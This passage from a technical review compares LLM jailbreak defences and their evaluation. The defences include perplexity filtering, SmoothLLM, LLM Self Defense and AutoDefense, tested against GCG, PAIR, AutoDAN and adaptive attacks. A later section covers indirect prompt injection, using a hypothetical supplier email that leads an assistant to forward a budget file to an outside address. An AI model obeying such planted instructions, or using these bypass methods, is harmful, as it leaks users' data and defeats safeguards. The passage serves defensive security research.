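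| AutoDAN (Liu's method) | 66% → 66%, Vicuna 13B, 2025; 2% → 2%, Llama 3 8B, 2025 | 66% → 52%, Vicuna 13B, 2025; 2% → 3%, Llama 3 8B, 2025 | not tested | 48% → 0%, Qwen2.5 0.5B, 2025 |
| Hand-written templates | 47.4% → 47.4%, Vicuna 13B, 2025; 7.8% → 7.8%, Llama 3 8B, 2025 | 47.4% → 40.2%, Vicuna 13B, 2025; 7.8% → 11.5%, Llama 3 8B, 2025 | 64.9% → 52.3%, Vicuna 13B, 2024 | 64.9% → about 5%, Vicuna 13B, 2024 |
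| Multi-turn attack (X-Teaming) | 96% → 99%, Vicuna 13B, 2025; 91% → 96%, Llama 3 8B, 2025 | 96% → 98%, Vicuna 13B, 2025; 91% → 85%, Llama 3 8B, 2025 | not tested | not tested |

In the LLM Self Defense column, "not tested" means not tested by Zeng and colleagues, whose study is the source of the column's only figure. *TeleAI-Safety* includes LLM Self Defense as well as GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, so these combinations can be tested.

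The perplexity filter and SmoothLLM can be compared within each row, because the same study ran both on the same attack with the same judge. LLM Self Defense and AutoDefense can be compared on hand-written templates for the same reason. No other comparison across a row is reliable. For example, AutoDefense's 13% against PAIR and SmoothLLM's 52% come from different judges, different prompts and target models that differ in size by a factor of 14. The gap is a good reason to test AutoDefense on PAIR with a larger model, but it doesn't establish that AutoDefense is four times as safe.

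### Why the rankings differ

A ranking depends heavily on the judge, though the judge matters more for some attacks than others. Chen and colleagues had 19 judges score the same attacks on an undefended Vicuna 7B. For GCG, the success rate ranged from 0% to 95%. Two of the judges are simple text-matching rules, which gave rates of 0% and 93%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the rate was 88%, and with GPT-5 it was 56%. For AutoDAN, all 19 judges gave rates between 49% and 51%. A study would therefore rank GCG far above AutoDAN if it used GPT-4, but below it if it used ByteDance's Doubao, which scored GCG at 31%.

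The choice of judge can also change how defences compare. Almost any judge will recognise the stock refusal that a perplexity filter returns. A keyword judge counts SmoothLLM's confused or half-useful replies as jailbreaks, but a judge that counts only the most harmful answers, like the one in Wang's study, does not. Chao and colleagues checked six judges against the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and answers. The keyword judge wrongly counted 64.2% of the harmless answers as jailbreaks, compared with 11.6% for Llama 3 70B.

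Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, traced one such error to curly apostrophes. They sent 250 prompts to each of seven open models. Their keyword judge gave Llama 3.1 8B an attack success rate of 40.8% and the older Llama 3 8B only 16.8%, which suggested that the newer model was much less safe. A language model that judged the content of the answers gave 18.4% and 17.2%. The keyword list contained refusal phrases with straight apostrophes, but Llama 3.1 often wrote "I can’t" with a curly one. At least 49 of the 102 Llama 3.1 answers that the keyword judge counted as successes were refusals. Removing those leaves 53 of 250, or 21.2%, which closes most of the gap.

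Niloy and Rahaman also used the faulty keyword judge when testing defences, and they call those results provisional. They had not yet validated the content judge against human labels, and a non-expert who did a preliminary check found much less harm than the judge had.

The results also depend on whether the attack prompts were saved in advance or generated anew against each defence. In their main comparisons, both Chao and colleagues and Lin and colleagues used prompts saved from attacks on undefended models. Wang and colleagues used both approaches. They kept the hand-written prompts fixed, used GCG and AutoDAN to generate one set of prompts for each target model, and ran TAP and X-Teaming anew against every defence.

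Fresh runs are more realistic, but their results also vary for reasons unrelated to the defence. This is clearest for TAP on Vicuna, which succeeded on 53% of requests with no defence and 83% with the perplexity filter, even though the filter blocked none of the prompts and so should have had no effect. With 100 requests, a 30-point difference is too large to be ordinary sampling error, so the two runs probably differed in some other way. SmoothLLM's 84% on the same test would suggest serious harm if the undefended run were the only baseline, but it is almost the same as the result with the filter. The success rates of the other fresh attacks changed by five points or less under the filter, so differences of that size between defences mean little.

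### Thresholds, settings and averages

Perplexity filters can perform very differently from one study to another. Wang and colleagues calculated perplexity with Llama 2 7B and set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any harmful request in JailbreakBench. Their filter let through 4% of the GCG prompts made for Vicuna but 62% of those made for Llama 3. Lin and colleagues report that no GCG attack succeeded against a perplexity filter on any of their three models.

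This may be partly because Llama 3 has a much larger vocabulary than Llama 2, so a suffix built from its tokens can contain longer pieces of words. Llama 2 has to split many of those pieces when it scores the suffix, and the end of a word is easy to predict from its beginning. This would lower the average perplexity even though the suffix is still nonsense. Vicuna is based on Llama 2 and shares its vocabulary, so the perplexity of its suffixes would not be lowered in this way. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, a filter that blocks nearly all GCG prompts for one model may need a new threshold or a new scoring model for another.

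Niloy and Rahaman tested a "perplexity filter" that adds up points for special characters, signs of encoding, non-Latin letters and mixed languages, and blocks prompts that score above 20. It does not calculate perplexity. They tried it on 20 prompts for each of two models, half disguised with ciphers or altered spelling and half written as role-plays. The attack success rate stayed at 50% on Mistral 7B and at 45% on Llama 3.1 8B. These results apply only to this scoring rule, and the study included no GCG prompts, the attack that perplexity filters are meant to stop.

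SmoothLLM's settings also vary between studies. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, repeats results in which Robey and colleagues changed 5% of the characters and cut PAIR's success on Vicuna from 82% to 47%. Chao and colleagues changed 10%, which should disrupt an attack more, but the rate fell only from 69% to 55%. Both studies used ten copies and the same set of requests. The undefended rates differ by 13 points, so the studies must have used different PAIR prompts or judged the answers differently, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of the extra changes.

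A single attack can strongly affect an average over attacks. On Llama 3, SmoothLLM had the highest average attack success rate of the 13 defence configurations in Wang's study, 30.3%, compared with 23.7% for no defence. Its average was higher because of ActorAttack, a set of 600 multi-turn prompts that succeeded 22.7% of the time without a defence and 89.3% with SmoothLLM. Without ActorAttack, SmoothLLM's average would be 23.0%, slightly lower than the undefended model's 23.8% and the perplexity filter's 24.0%.

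Wang and colleagues attribute SmoothLLM's poor average to its focus on suffixes, which would explain a lack of protection but not a fourfold rise in successful attacks. The 89.3% is also exactly the share of ActorAttack prompts that passed SmoothLLM, and the two figures are identical on Vicuna too, at 87.7%. If these figures are correct, every conversation that got past SmoothLLM received the highest possible harm score. It seems more likely that the program counted every prompt that passed SmoothLLM as a successful attack.

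## Attackers who know the defence

Most of the results so far come from prompts written or generated without the defence in mind. Researchers defending image classifiers relied on similar tests, and most of their defences failed once attackers adapted to them.

An attacker can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Jain and colleagues sort the defences against this into three groups. The first consists of detectors meant to recognise altered pictures, much as a perplexity filter is meant to recognise unnatural text. Attackers learned to fool the classifier and the detector with the same picture, even without the detector's weights. The second group cleaned the picture before the classifier processed it, as SmoothLLM disturbs a prompt. This often stalled the attacker's search program by depriving it of a useful gradient, the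 signal that shows which way to change the pixels, but attackers got through by changing the program. The third group trained the classifier on attacks. It held up best, but it protects only against a narrow class of attacks and usually makes the classifier less accurate.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke image-model defences published at leading conferences. They think language-model defences are tested less well now than image-model defences were a decade ago, because many studies reuse a fixed list of old jailbreaks or run a standard attack without adapting it to the defence.

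### What the attacker knows and can spend

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with full access has the model's weights and can calculate gradients. An attacker with partial access sends prompts and receives the probabilities of possible next tokens. An attacker with the least access sees only the text of the replies, like any user. Jain's gray-box attacker, who lacks the weights of the target and filter models, falls somewhere between the first and third levels.

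Knowing how a defence works helps an attacker more against some defences than others. If a perplexity filter uses a public scoring model, an attacker who knows which one can calculate each prompt's score in advance and send only prompts that will pass. An attacker who has SmoothLLM's code knows how it alters prompts but can't predict which characters it will randomly change. The PAIR attack uses only the target model's replies, so it doesn't require knowledge of the defence.

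Nasr and colleagues follow the tradition in security research of assuming that the attacker knows the design. Jain and colleagues point out that some successful commercial systems, including Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID, owe much of their security to secret model parameters. They also think full access makes little sense as a threat to an open model, because someone who has the weights can remove the safety training by training the model further and doesn't need a jailbreak.

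Image researchers usually limited how much an attacker could change a picture, because it still had to look normal to a person. Jain and colleagues see little point in such a limit for chatbots, because nobody inspects a prompt before the model answers it, so a long, unreadable attack is as useful as a short one. This is one reason they would limit the attacker's computation instead. That limit would constrain GCG, which needs 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier. Nasr and colleagues let their attackers use a lot of computation, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all.

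### Adaptive attacks on the perplexity filter

Jain and colleagues added low perplexity as a second goal for GCG and varied its weight. At the highest weight they tried before the attack stopped working, nearly all the prompts passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. At that weight, the attack was also hardly more successful than a harmful request with no suffix. They conclude that the filter works even against an attacker with full access, at least with the search programs of 2023.

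That conclusion fits their 20-token suffixes better than their shorter ones. At the same weight, 10-token suffixes succeeded 52% of the time on average without a filter, compared with 32% for 20-token ones. The 10-token suffixes also passed the windowed filter more often, 32% of the time compared with 17%. Jain and colleagues do not give the share of 10-token suffixes that both passed the filter and succeeded. It cannot exceed 32%, and would be about 17% if passing and succeeding were independent.

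Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues later tested a much stronger attack in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024). It combines a hand-refined template with a suffix found by random search. On 50 requests to Llama 2 7B, the attack succeeded 90% of the time with no filter and 62% of the time when they adapted it to a windowed perplexity filter. All the adapted prompts also passed the plain filter. Adapting the attack increased the median computation it needed about sevenfold. Boreiko and colleagues write that Jain's low success rates had created "a false sense of security".

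They also built a cheaper filter, which looks up how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a large body of text and blocks a prompt if any eight-token stretch is too unusual. This filter cut the success of the ordinary GCG and random-search attacks to practically zero. The next table gives success rates on 300 requests, first without the filter and then for attacks adapted to it:

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 13B | Average of ten models |
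|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% → 24% | 70% → 60% | 28% → 24% |
| Template and random search | 82% → 63% | 98% → 95% | 89% → 82% |
| AutoDAN (Liu's method) | 1% → 0% | 67% → 55% | 22% → 19% |
| PAIR | 4% → 2% | 19% → 17% | 13% → 13% |

In a test with recorded prompts, this filter would have appeared to stop both suffix attacks almost completely. Once adapted, they kept most of their success, and random search still did far better than PAIR. The GCG row is particularly relevant to Jain's result because it shows that GCG itself can pass a filter of this general kind without losing most of its effectiveness.

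Part of the gap between the two studies comes from the thresholds. Boreiko and colleagues set their filter to reject only 0.1% of ordinary text, while Jain's windowed filter rejected about 9% of ordinary instructions. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened theirs to reject 5% of ordinary text, random search struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama 2. A perplexity filter can therefore still give considerable protection against this attack, but only by blocking many more harmless prompts.

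### Adaptive attacks on SmoothLLM

GCG needs gradients, which SmoothLLM does not provide, so Robey and colleagues ran it on a stand-in that works similarly and does provide them. They then tested the resulting suffixes on SmoothLLM itself with ten copies. The suffixes did no better than those made on an undefended model, and the preprint's abstract describes SmoothLLM as resistant to adaptive GCG attacks.

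The attack may have failed because suffixes that survive random character changes are rare, or because the stand-in differs too much from SmoothLLM to lead the search to them. Random search doesn't need gradients, so it could target SmoothLLM directly. That would be slow, because each attempt would take ten queries and the random changes would make the results noisy, but it would rule out the stand-in as a cause of failure.

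Lin and colleagues published a broader adaptive test in May 2026 with Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing, their defence that damages each copy of a prompt and then repairs it. They ran PAIR directly against each defended model. In the table, the first figure is PAIR's success rate with prompts saved from an undefended model, and the second is its success rate when it attacked the defended one:

| Defence | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-3.5 |
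|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 12% | 32% | 56% |
| Perplexity filter | 96% → 98% | 12% → 12% | 32% → 32% | 42% → 46% |
| SmoothLLM | 52% → 60% | 6% → 8% | 24% → 28% | 34% → 40% |
| Semantic Smoothing | 22% → 28% | 4% → 4% | 14% → 16% | 24% → 22% |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify | 20% → 22% | 2% → 2% | 10% → 12% | 12% → 16% |
| Erase-and-check | 6% → 12% | 2% → 2% | 6% → 6% | 8% → 10% |

(The Semantic Smoothing and Disrupt-and-Rectify rows are for the versions in which a trained network chooses the rewriting.)

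PAIR did slightly better against SmoothLLM on all four models. If each test used 50 requests, as the even-numbered percentages suggest, the rises amount to one to four extra successes. The drop from 24% to 22% for Semantic Smoothing on GPT-3.5 would be a single request, which shows that differences this small can be noise. The perplexity filter could not get much worse, since most PAIR prompts already passed it.

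This is a mild adaptive attack, because PAIR responds to the defended system's replies but isn't told that the system alters characters or takes a vote. Lin and colleagues left GCG out of the test because they consider gradient-based attacks unusable against defences that provide no gradients. Robey's stand-in and random search both avoid the need for those gradients. The perplexity filter does provide gradients, and Jain and colleagues had already adapted GCG to it. The 0% that Lin and colleagues report for GCG behind that filter therefore applies only to saved suffixes.

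### Adaptive attacks on defences that check answers

Ji and colleagues included LLM Self Defense in the adaptive tests of their 2024 preprint, under the name LLMFilter. They ran PAIR and Liu's AutoDAN against the defended models on 50 harmful requests. They left out AutoDAN on GPT-3.5 because the attack needs token probabilities that the model didn't provide. The success rates were:

| Target model | Attack | No defence | LLM Self Defense | SmoothLLM, swaps |
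|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | PAIR | 76% | 44% | 48% |
| Vicuna 13B | AutoDAN | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| Llama 2 7B | PAIR | 16% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | AutoDAN | 36% | 28% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | PAIR | 52% | 28% | 36% |

With so few requests, LLM Self Defense and SmoothLLM perform about equally against PAIR. Neither comes close to stopping it on Vicuna or GPT-3.5.

LLM Self Defense did noticeably worse here than against saved prompts. On Vicuna, it had stopped 70% of the successful attacks from both methods when Ji and colleagues replayed saved prompts. Against the fresh attacks, it reduced PAIR's successes by 42% and AutoDAN's by 22%. (Shares are a fairer comparison than success rates, because every saved prompt worked on the undefended Vicuna, while the fresh attacks sometimes failed even without a defence.)

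The drop weakens the argument that checking only the answer keeps the attacker's tricks away from the filter model, because the prompt also determines the answer. An attacker who retries until an answer gets through will end up with answers that the filter model wrongly classifies as harmless, even if no prompt contains a trick aimed at the filter. A filter that catches 98% of a fixed set of harmful answers can therefore stop a much smaller share of attacks by someone who can retry. Some of the answers that got through may also have been milder and less useful, which the success rate does not measure.

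AutoDefense relies on the same argument. The main tests by Zeng and colleagues used fixed attack prompts, as did later tests by Wit and Pang and by Goren and colleagues. None of these tests used an attack tuned against AutoDefense, so they do not show how well it would resist one. The results for LLM Self Defense give reason to expect that such an attack would make AutoDefense somewhat less effective, but they do not show by how much, because AutoDefense's longer instructions caught far more harmful answers in the tests with fixed prompts.

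### What a failed attack shows

An adaptive attack may fail because no successful prompt exists or because the search missed one. Jain and colleagues raise the second possibility themselves. An attacker can change an image's pixels by tiny amounts, following the gradient, but has to replace a token in a prompt with a different one, which makes searching through text slow and unreliable.

Jain and colleagues had more success using GCG against a defence in which Llama 2 7B paraphrases prompts, getting the model to return a ten-token attack string unchanged. A defence can therefore survive an adaptive attack because the particular search program used handles that defence's constraint badly. Boreiko's results make this the likelier explanation for much of the perplexity filter's apparent strength in 2023, though the stricter threshold helped too. Whether it also explains SmoothLLM's results remains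 open, because the tests described here include no comparably strong attack on it.

Nasr and colleagues used stronger adaptive attacks on 12 published defences and broke all of them. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. This is a reason to distrust tests in which a defence's own designers failed to break it. The 12 did not include perplexity filtering, SmoothLLM, LLM Self Defense or AutoDefense, so there are no success rates for these four from this work.

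Defenders can reply that a defence is still useful if it makes attacks require more computation. Robey and colleagues argue that most of the computational burden falls on the attacker, since GCG needs about 256,000 queries per suffix. But the attacker runs these queries only when making a suffix, whereas SmoothLLM adds queries for every prompt, including harmless ones. With ten copies, it adds nine queries per prompt, so after about 28,000 prompts the defender has run as many extra queries as the attacker needed for the suffix.

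Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, as in cryptography, but not if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in a day. The adapted attack on the windowed filter needed much less than that. The median attack took about $2.3 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations, which an A100 could do in about 13 minutes at its theoretical peak and perhaps an hour in practice. An attacker can also do this work on a private copy of an open model, where no company can notice the queries. Boreiko and colleagues found that suffixes adapted to their filter often still worked on other models, including OpenAI's.

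The extra effort matters most where no easier attack works. On Vicuna 7B, PAIR succeeded 98% of the time behind a perplexity filter in Lin's test, so making suffixes harder to produce would hardly inconvenience an attacker. An attacker would have a good reason to run the random search on Llama 2 7B, where PAIR succeeded only 12% of the time.

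## Prompt injection: the same defences against instructions hidden in data

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the latest email in their inbox. The email is from a supplier and confirms a delivery date. It ends with a polite request for the assistant to forward the file "budget.xlsx" to the accounts team, at an address outside the user's company. The assistant writes a correct summary and forwards the file, and the user may never find out.

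This is a prompt injection. It works because the model receives the user's request and the email as one text and does not reliably treat only the request as instructions. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a Google DeepMind report from May 2025, calls this kind "indirect" and classes a jailbreak as a direct injection, because the user types the malicious text.

### How an injection differs from a jailbreak

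In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so a defence can refuse the whole prompt without hurting anyone else. In the email example, the user is innocent and still wants the summary. Refusing the request would protect the file, but it would also let anyone who can email the user stop the assistant from working. A good defence has to ignore the planted line and still summarise the rest.

Safety training helps less against prompt injection because the planted text can ask for an ordinary task that the model never learned to refuse, such as forwarding a file. Google's researchers point out that even a perfectly safe model could follow planted instructions because they look legitimate to it. They also found that models better at following instructions are sometimes easier to attack.

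In other respects, an injection is harder to write than a jailbreak. Many different answers would satisfy someone who wants bomb-making instructions, but the supplier needs one specific action. The supplier also has to write the email without knowing what else the conversation contains. Let $u$ be the user's request, $d$ the private data, $x$ the planted text and $M$ the model. The attacker looks for

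$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ \mathbb{E}_{u,d}\big[A(M(u,d,x),\,d)\big],$$

where $A$ is 1 if the model calls the attacker's chosen function with the private data in it, and 0 otherwise. The average is over requests and data that the attacker has to guess at.

The success rate of prompt injection is often easier to measure than that of jailbreaks. A program can check, for example, whether the assistant sent a passport number to the attacker, so nobody has to judge how harmful an answer is.

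### Perplexity filtering on planted text

The supplier's line is ordinary business English, so a perplexity filter has nothing to catch unless the attacker adds an unreadable string.

Google tested both kinds of planted text. In its synthetic conversations, the user has mentioned something private, such as a passport number, and then asks for a summary of an email or a calendar invitation. The planted text tells Gemini to send the private detail to the attacker. Three programs wrote these texts:

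- Beam Search starts from a plain instruction and appends random tokens, keeping those that make the action more likely. It resembles GCG but needs no gradients.
- Actor-Critic has one model write the text and another suggest improvements, using the target model's probabilities as a guide.
- TAP, adapted from the jailbreak of the same name, rewrites the text using only the target model's replies.

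The last two produce readable text. With the threshold set to flag at most 1% of harmless emails, the perplexity filter detected these shares of the planted texts on early versions of Gemini 1.5:

| Attack | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Search (unreadable string) | 75% | 68.75% |
| Actor-Critic (readable) | 0% | 0% |

The filter also detected none of TAP's texts on Pro. It did best on Beam Search texts, detecting 90% of them with a false positive rate of 0.56%. Google made these texts on Gemma 2, a smaller open model, and then used them against Gemini 1.5 Pro. A window of 20 tokens gave the best balance between detection and false alarms.

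Google says the filter works "extremely well" against Beam Search, but this overstates the result, since the filter missed between a tenth and almost a third of the texts. The samples were probably small, because the detection rates are consistent with 12 and 11 out of 16 texts on Flash and Pro, and 19 out of 21 for the transferred ones. The filter still clearly caught a larger share of these texts than of the readable attacks.

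Google then tested a wider set of defences on Gemini 2.0, using calendar invitations and passport numbers. Spotlighting inserts special tokens throughout the planted text and tells the model to distrust instructions between them. Self-reflection has Gemini check for an injection, and the warning tells it not to reveal private information. The user-instruction classifier is a separate model that checks whether the action fits what the user asked for. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the success rate of texts made without the defence, and the second is for texts made with the defence in place:

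| Defence | Actor-Critic | Beam Search | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Perplexity filter | 65.4% → 75.0% | 97.8% → 68.0% | 99.8% → 62.4% |
| Spotlighting | 18.0% → 82.4% | 13.0% → 64.8% | 75.2% → 82.2% |
| Self-reflection | 44.2% → 54.6% | 21.2% → 66.2% | 18.0% → 26.0% |
| Warning | 5.8% → 8.4% | 0.2% → 0% | 1.2% → 10.8% |
| User-instruction classifier | 0.2% → 0% | 0.4% → 0.4% | 0.4% → 3.0% |

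Beam Search still succeeded 97.8% of the time with the perplexity filter in place. Detection rates were around 70%, but they cover all the planted texts, while each success rate here is for the single text that did best. A filter can therefore catch 15 texts out of 16 and still score badly if the sixteenth gets through. The success rate is the better guide for email, since an attacker who finds one text that passes can send it to thousands of people. Making an effective text for the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

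The perplexity filter seems to have lowered Actor-Critic's success, although that attack writes readable text. This is possibly because the attack's text can include program code, which often has high perplexity, as Google's printed example does. Beam Search and TAP did worse when they ran against the filter than when they ignored it. Google suspects that the defended model gave them a poor signal for guiding their search. This does little to help a defender, because an attacker can use the texts made without the filter.

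Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, also found that planted text had a higher perplexity than clean documents, but the gap vanished when they repeated the planted text. Repetition lowers the average perplexity because a model can easily predict the second copy from the first. A filter that scores short windows might still flag the first copy.

### Random changes to a readable instruction

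SmoothLLM's character changes may well break a Beam Search string, but a few misspellings would leave the supplier's request as readable as the rest of the email.

Google's researchers did not test SmoothLLM, but one of their experiments bears on its premise. They took a crude planted instruction and repeatedly removed vowels and changed capital letters at random, keeping the version that worked best. After 100 steps, its success rate on 500 test prompts had risen from 4% to 32%. Shuffling the words made the instruction much less effective, because the model could no longer understand it. The experiment shows that a readable instruction can survive heavy misspelling and that some misspellings help the attacker. Because it selected the most successful changes, it does not show what an average change would do.

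Google tested spotlighting by inserting special tokens every eight characters, and found that they worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted text, much as SmoothLLM's insertions do. Against texts made without the defence, spotlighting reduced the success rate of Beam Search to 13% and of Actor-Critic to 18%. Against texts made with spotlighting in place, the rates were 64.8% and 82.4%. SmoothLLM could do better or worse, because unlike spotlighting it takes a vote and doesn't include an instruction to the model.

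SmoothLLM's vote would probably not help, because an injection may produce neither a refusal nor an openly harmful answer. The judge would then give every summary the same label, whether or not the assistant also forwarded the file, and SmoothLLM would return one of them at random. An injection that works on 10% of the altered copies would therefore work on 10% of requests, however many copies there are. A jailbreak with the same success rate per copy would almost never get a majority in a ten-copy vote.

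Suppose an assistant carries out the actions of each SmoothLLM copy before the vote. If each of ten copies independently has a 10% chance of forwarding the file, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. To prevent this, a developer would have to hold back every action until SmoothLLM had chosen an answer.

Character changes might stop the supplier's attack by accident, because they can damage the address. With 10% of characters changed, a 20-character address has about a 12% chance of staying intact. But the same changes would also damage the addresses of the user's real colleagues.

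### Judging an answer that looks harmless

In the email example, LLM Self Defense or AutoDefense would check an answer made up of a summary and a note that the assistant has sent the budget to the accounts team. This text contains no sign of harm for a filter model to detect.

AutoDefense's extra reasoning could even make the answer seem more innocent. Its first step would probably infer that someone wanted to share a budget with colleagues, and its second would reconstruct an ordinary request such as "Please forward the budget to accounts". This request doesn't violate the usage policy that the last agent applies. Adding more agents would not help, since none of them receives the user's actual request, which was only for a summary.

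Google's self-reflection defence is based on LLM Self Defense, but the model is given a description of prompt injection and asked whether one is present, instead of being asked about harm. It can also read the planted text as well as the answer. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, this version detected at least 98.7% of the texts from each attack, with a false positive rate of 2%. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, it detected between 65% and 88%, with no false positives. On Gemini 2.0, however, 66.2% of Beam Search attacks succeeded when Google tuned them against self-reflection.

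Detection ranged from 22.8% to 81.6% depending on which of three descriptions of prompt injection Google put in the model's instructions. Detection was also far higher when the model read only the planted text than when it read both the text and the answer. This suggests that the useful evidence was in the input. The good results on Gemini 1.5 therefore support asking a model to look for planted instructions, but they do not support the premise that the harm is visible in the answer.

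Wang and colleagues tested whether defences built for jailbreaks also work against prompt injections by giving 203 injection samples from a public dataset to guardrails that are themselves language models. The guardrails kept assessing safety instead of printing what the injected instructions asked for, but their ability to filter out the samples was "modest at best". The guardrails did not include LLM Self Defense or AutoDefense. The samples were also a fixed set, so the test does not show whether a text written specifically to make a guardrail follow injected instructions would succeed.

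Checking the answer can still work if the filter model judges whether the assistant's action fits the user's request, rather than whether it is harmful. Google's user-instruction classifier makes this comparison without reading the planted text. If a user asked for a summary, the classifier only has to decide whether they would expect the assistant to forward a budget. With this classifier in place, no attack on Gemini 2.0 succeeded more than 3% of the time, even after Google tuned the attacks against the classifier.

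AutoDefense hides the user's prompt from the filter model. In a prompt injection, this removes the best evidence, because the user's prompt is the only trustworthy part of the conversation.

The classifier may miss a malicious action that fits the user's request. For example, if the user asks the assistant to forward all work emails to another account, planted text could change the destination. An attacker could also try to make the assistant include instructions for the classifier in the action itself. Google did not measure how often the classifier blocks actions that the user wanted. It also cautions that the classifier and the warning probably work better in its simple tests, where the attacker needs only one extra action, than they would against longer attacks.

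### What researchers now use instead

*PIArena* (April 2026), a platform for testing injection attacks and defences, sorts current defences into two groups. Prevention-based defences try to make the model complete the user's task even when the data contains planted instructions. Detection-based defences try to detect those instructions. Both aims concern who gave an instruction, whereas the four jailbreak defences look for strange text or harmful content.

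Chang and colleagues list StruQ, SecAlign and DataSentinel as examples of defences that involve special training. StruQ and SecAlign train the target model to follow the user's instructions and ignore those in the data, and DataSentinel trains a separate model to detect planted instructions. Other detectors examine the target model's internal activity while it processes the data. On Gemma 2, Google tested a detector that tracks the model's attention. With a false positive rate of 10%, it caught 87% of Beam Search texts and 69% of Actor-Critic texts.

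A different approach limits what the assistant can do if an injection succeeds. CaMeL, which Google's report recommends studying alongside better training, treats the model as untrusted and puts the protection in the system around it, so the defence doesn't rely on a model to recognise every planted instruction.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, found that earlier work on prompt injection consisted mostly of case studies, and built a common test with five attacks, ten defences, ten models and seven tasks. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested existing defences on more varied tasks and against adaptive attacks, and checked whether each defence made the model worse at ordinary work. They concluded that the defences were less successful than their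 designers had reported.

Google's own training of Gemini 2.5 shows how much the choice of test matters. The company generated thousands of successful injections and trained the model to carry out the user's request instead. On 1,799 saved prompts made for Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Google then ran the attacks afresh against Gemini 2.5:

| Planted in | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
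|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Calendar invitation | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |
| Calendar invitation | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar invitation | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |

The training stopped the attack that uses unreadable strings almost every time, but readable instructions often still worked. Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut TAP's success rate with calendar invitations from 94.6% to 6.2%. But the warning may be hard to use in a real product, because a user might want the assistant to send a passport number to a travel agent.

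## Combining defences, and what they cost ordinary users

Google cut TAP's success rate on Gemini 2.5 to 6.2% by combining two defences, special training and a warning. A developer can combine the four jailbreak defences too, since some act on the prompt and others on the answer. But every added check blocks some harmless prompts, and most chatbots receive far more harmless prompts than attacks.

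### Why most blocked prompts are harmless

Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts, of which 100 are attacks. A filter catches all 100 but has a false positive rate of 9%, about the average Jain and colleagues measured for their windowed perplexity filter. It also blocks about 90,000 harmless prompts, so only one in 900 blocked prompts is an attack.

If a share $\pi$ of all prompts are attacks, and the filter has a true positive rate $t$ and a false positive rate $f$, the share of blocked prompts that are attacks is

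$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

When attacks are this rare, the result depends mostly on $f$:

| False positive rate | Harmless prompts blocked | Attacks among blocked prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 89,991 | 1 in 901 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 1 in 101 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 2 |

This is why Jain and colleagues suggest passing flagged prompts to a second defence. If that defence blocks 1% of the harmless prompts it receives, about 900 users get a refusal instead of 90,000. They also suggest using the flags to look for malicious users. That would need care, because someone who pastes error logs into a chatbot every day would be flagged often.

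But the second check examines only what the first one flags. If half of the 100 attacks were PAIR prompts, a perplexity filter would pass nearly all of those 50 to the target model. A good first filter can flag many harmless prompts, but it has to catch almost every attack. The perplexity filter does this only for suffix attacks.

### When two filters miss the same attacks

Take two filters that each miss 20% of attacks and block 5% of harmless prompts. The result of combining them depends on the blocking rule and on whether the filters make the same mistakes:

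| Rule | Attacks missed, independent errors | Attacks missed, same errors | Harmless prompts blocked, independent errors | Harmless prompts blocked, same errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block if either filter flags the prompt | 4% | 20% | 9.75% | 5% |
| Block only if both flag it | 36% | 20% | 0.25% | 5% |

When a system blocks every prompt that either filter flags, a second filter helps most if it catches attacks the first one misses, but it also adds its own false alarms. Sending only flagged prompts to a second check, and blocking those that both checks flag, stops fewer harmless prompts but can miss more attacks.

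Perplexity filtering and SmoothLLM both rely on weaknesses of unreadable suffixes, so they are a poor combination against fluent attacks. Wang and colleagues tested each defence alone. The perplexity filter let through every prompt from eight of their nine attacks, so putting it in front of another defence would not help against those eight. It could help against the ninth, GCG. On Vicuna, GCG succeeded 14% of the time against SmoothLLM, but only 4% of its prompts got through the filter, so using both should reduce its success rate to at most about 4%.

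Pairing the perplexity filter with a check on the answer makes more sense, because a fluent prompt can pass the filter and still produce an openly harmful answer. The available tests don't measure that pair, either on saved prompts or against an attacker who searches for prompts that both checks miss.

### Checking both the prompt and the answer

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested one kind of combination, in which the same filter checks both the prompt and the answer. The study, published in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, covers ten attacks, seven target models and 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic.

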